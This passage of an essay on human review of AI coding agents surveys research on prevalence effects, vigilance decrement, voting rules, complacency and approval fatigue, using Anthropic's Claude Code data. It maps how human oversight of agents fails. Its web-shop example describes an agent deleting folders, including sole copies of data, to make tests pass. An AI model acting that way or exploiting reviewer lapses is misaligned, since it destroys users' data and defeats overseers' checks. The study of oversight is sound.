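The standard explanation for the prevalence effect is a stricter criterion, and a lot of evidence supports it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, as often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

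People may also stop searching too soon. Someone looking for a knife in a crowded X-ray examines one object after another and eventually gives up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that every correct "no target" answer teaches people to give up a little earlier, until they stop before they would normally have found the target. Eye-tracking studies offer some support. According to the summary in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), people often never look directly at rare targets, and when they do, they more often mistake them for something harmless.

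Haste may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave participants "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, but the participants still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff reply that watching one's own speed is a second task, and that people may have waited before starting to search rather than searching for longer.

Fleck and Mitroff think instead that people often see the rare target but have pressed "no target" so many times that their finger moves before they can stop it. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or saw, among up to 17 photographs of other objects. Only ten of them could press a key during the next search to reverse their last answer.

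| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people who could press a key to correct an answer caught well over half of the tools they had first missed. Misses accounted for 94% of their corrections. Even people without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, though nobody told them about the error. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence does not affect the miss rate when people can correct their answers.

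Their data don't fully support that conclusion. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, in which the effect persisted in a harder search through simulated luggage.

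Wolfe and Van Wert raised a further objection in 2010 to the idea that repetition alone makes people careless (abstract quoted in Schneier, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 2010). They put a target in 98% of the bags. People did not press "target" faster and faster, as they should have if repetition alone made them careless, but they did raise more false alarms. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both how much evidence people need and how long they search before answering "no target".

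Fleck and Mitroff's figures also show a limit of signal detection theory. Hit and false-alarm rates can show that people lean towards answering "no target", but not whether the bias is in their judgement or in their physical response. For the people who could not correct their answers, d′ works out at about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion gets steadily stricter as targets become rarer. This pattern is consistent with people demanding more evidence before they report a target. But in the group that could correct their answers, which performed much the same before corrections, many people knew within seconds that they had answered wrongly.

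The newest explanation is that people's minds wander when they rarely find a target. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search online for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People who saw few targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, and people missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses that accounted for mind wandering, how often targets appeared added little to the prediction of who would miss one.

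Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect, with good reason. Mind wandering made "no target" answers slower, whereas rarity makes them faster. It also led to more false alarms, a sign of lower sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity when targets were rare. Mind wandering was also self-reported, and people who suspect they made a mistake may conclude that their mind had wandered.

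These explanations can all be partly right, and more than one seems to have applied in the mammogram study. In the laboratory, the radiologists missed 12% of cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases. In the clinic, they missed 30% and wrongly flagged 20%. If a stricter criterion had caused all the extra misses, false alarms should have fallen to about 10%. Some of those misses may therefore have come from shorter searches or wandering attention, although with 50 healthy mammograms the gap between 10% and 20% is only five cases.

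The explanations call for different remedies. A short delay before a command runs would help a reviewer who pressed approve too quickly, but would do little for one who had decided that the command was probably fine.

### Why a majority vote can make misses worse

Asking several people to review each action, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, can backfire when harm is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using data that Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. In two experiments, 39 and 57 students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They knew what share of each block of images was cancerous but got no feedback on their answers. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

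For each image, Epping and colleagues drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority, repeating this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer mistakes than the average student. But at 10% prevalence it missed more cancerous cells than the average student did, and its miss rate rose as the group grew from one to three, five and seven. At 90% prevalence the majority instead made more false alarms, and their rate also rose with group size.

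The algebra for three reviewers shows why. Suppose each catches a harmful action with probability H, independently of the others. A majority catches it if all three do, which has probability H³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3H²(1 − H). The majority's hit rate is therefore

H³ + 3H²(1 − H).

This is smaller than H whenever H is below one half, so a majority vote improves detection only when most reviewers would catch the problem on their own.

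The result is very different if any one of the three reviewers can stop the action. A harmful action then gets through only if all three miss it, so their combined hit rate is 1 − (1 − H)³. The table compares the two rules for the very good team from the earlier example, Trueblood and colleagues' students, and Anthropic's testers. The testers' false-alarm rate of 3% is again a guess.

| One reviewer | Majority of three | Any one of three |
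|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly stops 2% | Catches 97%, wrongly stops 0.1% | Catches 99.9%, wrongly stops 6% |
| Catches 49% | Catches 48% | Catches 87% |
| Catches 13.6%, wrongly stops 3% | Catches 5%, wrongly stops 0.3% | Catches 36%, wrongly stops 9% |

When three good reviewers decide by majority vote, they catch more harmful actions and wrongly stop fewer harmless ones. For the company with 10,000 actions a day, this would cut wrong stops from about 200 to about 12. For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, a majority vote would make an already poor hit rate much worse. Letting any one of these reviewers stop an action would nearly triple both the hit rate and the wrong stops, and each action would take three people's time.

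The last column is a best case because it assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Reviewers who see the same mostly harmless stream will all need more evidence before they flag an action, and most people misjudge some commands, such as `npm run analyze` in the browser game. If three reviewers all miss the same actions, the second and third add nothing. Epping and colleagues did not test a rule that lets any one reviewer stop an item, so it isn't clear how much of the theoretical gain would occur in practice.

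### From pictures to commands

A permission prompt stays in view, as an X-ray does, so the visual search experiments are a better guide to approving agent actions than tasks where the signal appears only briefly. The stricter criterion for flagging a target should carry over most easily to agent review, because its formula is the same for pictures and text.

It is less clear whether reviewers also stop searching early. A short command has little to search through, but a long script has more, as does the log that players of the browser game could have read above the prompt. Pace may matter as well. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average and saw 1,400 pictures, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. For this reason, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that pressing the wrong key explains many missed tumours.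 A developer who dismisses permission prompts in a second or two is closer to their participants, but has no key to undo an approval once `rm -rf` has run.

Harmful agent actions may also be much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that most studies put a target in 2% to 5% of displays, and few went below 1%. The best data on rarer targets come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analysed millions of searches from the game, describes the relationship between frequency and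 detection as logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency would lower the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

In the game, particular items were rare. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, they may include deleted folders, leaked keys and packages with misleading names, and each kind will be rarer than harmful actions overall. A reviewer might see a particular trick only once in a career. Players may also have missed the rarest items partly because they had hardly ever seen them. If so, showing reviewers examples would help even if harmful actions stayed just as rare.

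The effect may be weaker when people don't know how rare the signals are. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people instead counted more things as targets as real ones became rarer. Trueblood and colleagues' students got no feedback and still missed half of the rare cells, but they had been told in advance how rare those cells were. Developers get neither feedback nor advance information about how rare harm is, but they may still conclude that it is rare because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

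*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiment, 226 people sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth ones. An AI system had selected these images for people because it was least suited to judge them. When most of the images were of one type, people became less accurate on the common type but not on the rare one. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. A reviewer who sees only actions flagged by an automated filter, and expects many of them to be harmful, could likewise begin to doubt a long run of "harmless" answers.

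Researchers could easily adapt the luggage experiment to test whether the effect holds for commands. They could mix the same 20 dangerous commands with 20 harmless ones for half of the reviewers and with 980 for the other half, and tell both groups to look for dangerous commands. They would need to spread the dangerous commands evenly through both sets and compare reviewers after the same number of prompts, because a reviewer who reaches the thousandth prompt has also been working for much longer.

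## What happens as a review session gets longer

A reviewer who has answered a thousand prompts has also been working for hours, and the time alone can make people miss more. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monitoring session the vigilance decrement. The Royal Air Force encountered it during the Second World War, when radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines as a watch went on. The operators were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention. Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

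### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's participants watched a black pointer move around a blank white dial, one step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, this happened 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the pointer's moves were double steps.

Some participants watched for jumps for two hours without a break. The number they caught fell sharply from the first half-hour to the second, then declined more slowly (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives the initial drop as about 10%.

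Mackworth also tried several ways of changing the session. When participants took a half-hour break after the first half-hour, their performance recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when they were told by phone, after an hour, to try harder. A third group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert in the zone and to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

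Klein and Feltmate group the telephone call with the rest break, as an interruption, rather than treating it as evidence that encouragement works. They write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The danger zone supports their interpretation, because it gave people a reason to concentrate without interrupting them. If they are right, a message reminding reviewers to stay alert might help for a while, but only because it breaks up the work.

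Later studies found similar timing with many other tasks. The loss is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. But in the picture task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, where some pictures stay on screen slightly longer than others, detection falls within three minutes.

The size of the loss is less certain than its timing. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of people watching for simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. Commands on a screen mostly stay still, so the smaller loss may be the better guide. But Teichner found that none of the studies was really acceptable by the criteria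 he started with. Few researchers had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, many had averaged results over periods as long as 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the fall, and participants had had too little practice.

### Sensitivity, criterion, or not looking

A reviewer who misses more harmful actions after an hour may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, started to require more evidence before flagging an action, or stopped looking for part of the time.

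In 1963 two pairs of researchers used signal detection theory to study why people miss more signals as time goes on, and they reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused. They found that sensitivity fell, even when participants had to choose between alternatives so that their criterion could not affect the result. Both results had limits. Broadbent and Gregory's participants hadn't missed more signals over time, so there was no decline to explain. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory tried again with flashes of light and again found no loss of sensitivity.

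One possible explanation was the pace of the two tasks. Jane Mackworth later asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes, and their sensitivity fell over the session when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Psychologists call the number of items per minute, whether or not they are signals, the event rate. When it is higher, people catch far fewer signals and usually decline more. They still do worse at high event rates when researchers keep the prevalence equal, so the effect is not only due to the lower prevalence in a faster stream with the same number of signals per hour.

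Raja Parasuraman turned these findings into a rule in the late 1970s. He argued that sensitivity fell only when items came at least every 2.5 seconds or so and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one experiment, he played sounds at either 15 or 30 a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each burst contained everything they needed. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they do when people become stricter about what they report. Sensitivity fell only for people who compared loudness from memory at the fast pace.

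The rule did not survive in its simple form. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average effect size of 0.71. To get this figure, they divided the drop from the first to the last period of a session by a measure of how much the results varied. Tasks with fast items and comparison from memory showed a drop of 0.72 or 0.76, depending on the material. But the largest average drop, 0.91, was for slow tasks in which people didn't have to remember anything, though only seven conditions were of this kind. (The measure of variation probably leaves out stable differences between people, so 0.71 may look larger than it would on the scale that most readers of psychology are used to.)

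See and colleagues also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive ones, which used letters, numbers or other symbols. Reviewing agent actions is a cognitive task that relies on memory, because the reviewer has to compare each command with what the agent is supposed to be doing. Only eight of the 138 conditions were both cognitive and reliant on memory. In those eight, sensitivity fell by about as much as it did overall, at both slow and fast paces, but eight conditions with simple symbols are weak evidence about reviewing shell commands.

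#### How a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity

Many of these apparent losses may not be real, since a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already near zero. Suppose a reviewer starts by catching 80% of harmful actions and stopping 0.1% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.9. The criterion then becomes half a standard deviation stricter, with no change in d′. The hit rate falls to about 63% and the false-alarm rate to below 0.02%. But if each period contains only 300 harmless actions, the researcher will probably see no false alarms in either one. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, the researcher has to substitute a small rate, say 0.17%. Using that rate for both periods gives a d′ of about 3.8 at first and 3.3 later, an apparent drop of 0.5 even though sensitivity didn't change.

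Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by making false alarms more common. People read a series of words and responded to those that named a four-legged creature. For one group, some of the non-target words named creatures without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity appeared to fall when they analysed all the words together, but not when they compared only the targets with these misleading words. The criterion became stricter in both analyses. They concluded that the usual explanation, lost sensitivity, has "little basis in empirical fact".

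Fraulini and colleagues objected to the theory and methods behind this conclusion, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older research. Low false-alarm rates cannot easily explain Jane Mackworth and Taylor's result, for example, because most of their conditions had many false alarms. The low rates in later studies still leave the average of 0.71 in doubt.

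#### Looking away

Jerison and Pickett raised the possibility that people simply stop looking in 1963, the same year as the first signal detection studies. This is easy to mistake for a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion at once. The good reviewer from the earlier examples catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. Suppose that after half an hour this reviewer approves a quarter of the actions without reading them and judges the rest as well as ever. The hit rate falls to 67.5% and the false-alarm rate to 1.5%. These rates give a d′ of 2.6, down from 3.3, and a criterion of about 0.9, up from 0.4. An analyst would report that the reviewer had become both less sensitive and stricter, when the only change was that the reviewer had stopped reading every action.

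Recent studies have tried to separate the three changes by varying signal strength. Someone who is looking should almost never miss a very strong signal, so such misses suggest that people weren't looking. One of these studies found evidence for all three changes over a session. But when another team applied the method to a large set of existing data, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, and the results pointed to lapses of attention instead.

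The stricter criterion is the most consistent finding from 75 years of research. Klein and Feltmate still think that sensitivity sometimes falls, and they want researchers to re-examine which tasks cause this, using methods that avoid these errors. A company could test its own reviewers by including both blatantly and subtly harmful test actions. If reviewers begin to miss the blatant ones after an hour, they have probably stopped reading.

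### Tired, bored, or used to it

*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) divides the main theories of why attention declines over time into overload and underload. According to overload theories, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up mental resources. According to underload theories, the task is too monotonous to hold attention. Mind-wandering theories are close to underload theories, but add that attention shifts to the person's own thoughts.

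Another theory is that people say "yes" less often as they learn how rare the signals are. Participants often practise with far more signals than they will meet in the real session, so at first they expect too many and say "yes" too readily. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this theory. If the theory is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the prevalence effect developing over the first half-hour.

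The theories lead to different predictions, set out here in simplified form.

| Theory | What a break should do | What a more demanding task should do |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Restore detection, if the person really rests | Make detection fall faster |
| Underload | Restore detection, even if the person just does something different | Make detection fall more slowly |
| Mind wandering | Restore detection, if it brings attention back to the task | Make detection fall more slowly, by leaving less room for other thoughts |
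| Learning how rare signals are | Little, since people still know that signals are rare | Little, unless signals also become more or less common |

Mackworth's half-hour break worked, as all but the last theory would predict. The telephone call is harder for overload theories to explain, because it gave participants no rest and, if anything, more to do. Very short interruptions can work too. In one experiment, people watched a clock and responded to occasional flashes of light. They missed more signals and reacted more slowly over time, but 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Half a minute seems too short to recover from exhaustion, but breaks that frequent may keep people from becoming exhausted in the first place.

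Bergum and Lehr also found in 1962 that rest breaks improved performance on a vigilance task. Some other studies have found no benefit from breaks. One suggested reason is that people who don't know when the break will end have to keep watching for the restart, which is another vigilance task.

The evidence on how task difficulty affects detection over time is contradictory. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, and their detection fell from the first signal, which fits overload theories. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, which fits underload theories. Loeb and his colleagues later found that extra mental demand improves detection only up to a fairly low level, after which detection falls again.

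Performance that doesn't decline can still be poor. Adams's participants missed many signals throughout. A team of reviewers that caught 14% of harmful actions in both the first and last ten minutes would show no vigilance decrement, but it would miss too many to be reliable.

Practice also seems to matter. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until they could detect a signal more or less automatically. Their detection then held steady through the session, while people who still had to think about each item got worse. A reviewer might learn to spot `rm -rf` this way, but would always have to think about whether a particular folder holds the only copies of last year's invoices, because the answer is different each time.

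Boredom and daydreaming don't fully explain why attention declines during a session. Jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, in a pattern much like the human one, and caffeine reduces their decline. Habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps repeating, may be a simpler explanation for the spiders' decline. Broadbent concluded decades ago that no single theory would explain everything, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary by job.

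### A prompt that waits for an answer

In Mackworth's test, anyone who looked away at the wrong second missed the signal for good, whereas a permission prompt waits. This may be a crucial difference. In *Decision and Stress* (1971), Broadbent reviewed the research and reached three conclusions about what happens over time:

- If items come quickly, sensitivity falls.
- If items come slowly and signals are brief, sensitivity holds but the criterion becomes stricter.
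- If signals stay until somebody notices them, detection does not decline.

In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 prompts, although by the last of these rules, a developer who answers permission prompts should do as well at the end of a session as at the start. The relative drop was about 70%, compared with roughly 10% for Mackworth's participants. Slower testers may have dropped out by then, but even so, the decline probably had another cause besides the one that makes people miss jumps of a clock hand.

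A permission prompt stays on screen only until the reviewer clicks, so a developer who habitually answers in one second effectively turns it into a brief signal. In vigilance experiments, detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. A radar operator whose attention lapses for a moment can still notice a signal that stays on the screen, but a developer who clicks "approve" without reading gets no second chance.

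Learning may also explain part of the fall. Broadbent's rule applies to watches in which signals are rare but people expect them. Anthropic's testers had no warning of any danger, and each harmless prompt gave them more reason to think that none would come. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's disk experiment, people became less willing over time to report a larger disk, especially when larger disks were rare, but their ability to tell the disks apart did not change. The testers may also have come to trust the agent, or grown impatient to finish the coding task that the prompts kept interrupting. These causes depend on how many harmless prompts a person has answered and how long each one takes, rather than on how long the session has lasted, so 50 prompts in ten minutes might do as much damage as 50 in two hours.

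For the same reason, a coffee break might not help much if a developer is answering prompts while coding. The developer would come back rested, but with the same expectations and the same wish to get on with the work.

Other review jobs, especially watching a live session, are more like the laboratory tasks. The table compares the pace of several tasks. The figure for watching an agent comes from the run described earlier, which had 98 actions in 22 minutes.

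| Task | Items per minute | What happens to a signal that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 60 | It is over in a second |
| Parasuraman's fast sounds | 30 | It is over almost at once |
| Airport X-ray screening | 12 to 20 | The bag goes through |
| Reading a log, at ten seconds per action | 6 | It stays in the log |
| Watching one agent live | 4 to 5 | It scrolls out of view |

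A single agent is slow by these standards, so Broadbent's second rule would apply to someone watching it live. That person should become stricter over time about what they flag, without losing the ability to recognise harm. Six such agents would together produce about 27 actions a minute, just above the pace at which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to fall for people who compare each item with something in memory. A person watching six agents has six tasks to remember. The threshold comes from tones and flashes, which take no time to read, so with commands, sensitivity could well start to fall at fewer actions a minute.

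Agents also act at irregular intervals. In the laboratory, items usually arrive on a regular schedule, so people can rest briefly between them. When Scerbo and his colleagues made the timing unpredictable, people had to watch constantly and did worse. An agent may wait ten minutes and then run eight commands in eight seconds. A person watching it would have to stay ready the whole time for a burst too fast to read.

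Security analysts already do similar work, reviewing alerts that software generates from signs of possible attacks on a company's network. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous, with many alerts, mostly false, that analysts have to investigate one by one. A team that spends all day on agent actions flagged by an automated filter would be in much the same position. Each alert stays open until someone deals with it, so Broadbent's third rule might protect the analysts, but only as long as they have time to read what is in the queue.

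### Airport screeners and lifeguards

European rules require airport security screeners to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes and either take a break or do something else. Their work is similar to full-time approval of agent actions, since they see one item after another, nearly all of them harmless, and have to clear or stop each one. Screeners typically spend three to five seconds on an image, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*.

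Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether the 20-minute limit is too strict in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). For four months at an international airport, about 20 screeners inspected cabin bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a similar group kept to 20 minutes. When the workload was low or average, the hit rate stayed stable over the hour. When it was high, screeners inspected images faster as the session went on, and their hit rate fell. Buser and colleagues suggested that airports consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

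This result fits Broadbent's rule better than an explanation based on tiredness alone. Over an hour, the screeners' performance measurably declined only when a busy queue limited how long each X-ray image could wait. But the study had so few screeners that it could have missed a small decline when the queue was not busy. The screeners also knew that their work mattered to flight safety, while a developer approving commands may not feel that as much is at stake.

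Lifeguards have a harder time, because a swimmer in trouble may go under within a minute and lifeguards can't pause what they are watching. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite research in which lifeguards' detection began to decline after as little as five minutes of continuous watching. Experience, memory and the number of bathers affected the size of the decline but did not prevent it. They also cite a review of studies from the armed forces, healthcare, nuclear plants, air traffic control and lifeguarding, which found declines within 5 to 15 minutes.

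Sharpe and colleagues argue from this that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise, though they admit that the evidence is not conclusive. They probably overstate how much time matters. The effect sizes in the review, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources, which in studies of this type normally includes lasting differences between people. A small but very consistent decline can therefore produce a value above 0.70.

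They also acknowledge the argument that experienced workers can partly make up for lapses by using what they know about the situation. A radar operator in a laboratory can only stare at the dial, but a reviewer who knows the agent is about to clean up temporary files can relax while it runs the tests and look closely when it starts deleting things. This makes a long session more bearable, but it works only for harm that comes when the reviewer expects it.

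### How long a session should be

Sharpe and colleagues complain that this research has not led to agreed limits on continuous monitoring. The evidence supports a fairly short limit for people who watch agents live, particularly if they watch several. In vigilance experiments, half of the loss in performance comes within 15 minutes and most of it within half an hour, so a two-hour limit would be far too late to prevent it. Twenty minutes is a sensible starting point, although no experiment has shown that it is better than 15 or 30 for this work.

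The case is weaker for people who approve actions at their own pace. The airport study suggests that they could work for longer, perhaps 40 minutes or an hour, if nobody hurries them. Their speed may be a better warning sign than the length of their session. A reviewer who took ten seconds per action at the start and now takes three is no longer spending the time on each prompt that made the task easier than the clock test. But some reviewers speed up because they have learned to recognise routine commands, so a company would need to check whether their hit rate has fallen.

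A break can include other work. The telephone call and the 30-second interruptions suggest that a change can restore detection even without much rest, and European screeners may switch to another task when their 20 minutes are up. Investigating a flagged action in detail or talking to a developer about what an agent was meant to do might serve as a break, but switching to another agent's output probably would not, since the work is the same. If overload theories are right, the other task should also be easier than reviewing, and the reviewer should know how long it will last.

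Suppose the good team from the earlier example, which has a 90% hit rate and faces ten harmful actions a day, works in two-hour sessions. If its hit rate drops to 80% after the first half-hour of each session, it will catch 82.5% on average and miss about 640 harmful actions a year, compared with 365 if breaks kept it at 90%. Preventing those 275 misses would justify a good deal of inconvenience. Breaks would prevent a much smaller share of misses for a team that catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. That team would miss about 3,150 harmful actions a year, and would still miss about 3,030 if breaks kept it at the 17% that testers managed early in a session.

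## How a good track record reduces checking

A well-rested reviewer may still approve an agent's actions without checking them because the agent has always been right so far. Psychologists call this automation complacency. It differs from tiredness because a break does not change the reviewer's opinion of the agent. It is harder to distinguish from the prevalence effect, which also occurs when people have no automated system to trust, as in the X-ray searches. A complacent reviewer relies on the system to be right and may not look at all. With AI agents, the two usually occur together because an agent that is nearly always right rarely takes harmful actions.

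### Steady and changing automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested complacency in 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

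After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so tiredness alone cannot explain the difference. The rarity of missed malfunctions probably can't explain it either, because a routine that alternates between two levels should miss about as many as the two steady routines do on average.

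When monitoring was people's only task, they caught malfunctions very efficiently, and a steady routine made no difference. So complacency in this experiment seems to have been more a way of dividing attention than blind faith. People who were busy with other things shifted attention away from whatever seemed to need it least. A developer who answers permission prompts while coding is in that position, unlike a full-time reviewer. But the malfunctions must have been frequent enough to measure within half-hour sessions, so people with a single task may not do as well when harm occurs once a month.

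Some of the people with steady automation had automation that was consistently poor. Complacency may therefore depend on predictability as well as on a good record, and an agent that makes the same few mistakes every day could also make its reviewer complacent.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports complacency in both novices and experts, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if people practise with a system that works, because each session gives them more reason to trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a developer might approve a bad command because the agent proposed it, or assume that an action must be safe because it was not flagged. Neither training nor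 instructions prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

### Losing the skill to step in

People who check less also practise less. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about industrial plants and cockpits, where designers automate most of the work and leave a person to take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so after years of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something is already wrong.

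Knowledge also fades. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Manual operators used to arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel when an alarm sounds.

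The argument about manual skill carries over poorly to permission prompts, because a developer doesn't have to respond quickly and can look things up first. The argument about knowledge carries over well. A developer who had set up the web shop's old exports would probably remember that there was no second copy, but one whose agent has run the server for a year might not think to check whether there was one.

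Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. In the web shop example, the disk filled up at action 5, and the agent deleted folders until the tests passed again. A developer who looked only at the test results would have seen a brief failure followed by success.

Requiring people to do something at every step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Plants traditionally made operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can click "approve" in the same way. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training that person. The paper is an argument based on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly skill disappears, so we can't tell from it whether a developer would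 be out of practice after a month or after five years.

### Approving as a habit

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this fatigue appeared within weeks in Claude Code, and that the more approvals users saw, the less attention they paid to each.

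Developers who approve prompts without checking them seem to act more from habit than from fatigue, so rest may not help. Approving lets the work continue, while refusing takes more effort because the developer has to explain what the agent should do instead. Almost every approval turns out fine. After several hundred of them, seeing the prompt can be enough to trigger the click, as Fleck and Mitroff suspected of people who kept pressing "no target". Mitchell and colleagues describe this in terms of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, deliberate one. Routine decisions trigger the fast mode, and people do not easily switch to the slow one in the middle of a task.

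Someone who believes the agent is unreliable can still click through its prompts out of habit, which may partly explain why the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security problems were no more careful. Habit and complacency should also respond to different remedies. News that the agent had just deleted someone's files should make a complacent reviewer more careful, but it might not change what a habitual clicker does. A prompt that looked unfamiliar or needed a different response should interrupt the habit without changing the reviewer's opinion of the agent.

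### Rules that outlast the decision

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, which let certain types of command run without approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created one by hand for shell commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, which saves a lot of clicking and adds little risk. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming language such as Python, which can do nearly anything the shell can. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything without asking. If the web shop's developer had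 allowed all `rm` commands after seeing the harmless one at action 7, action 8 would have run without a prompt.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A single click puts someone in this group, so the figure is weak evidence of how people usually work. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts switched off, 25%, is better evidence because it counts sessions rather than people who ever tried the setting.

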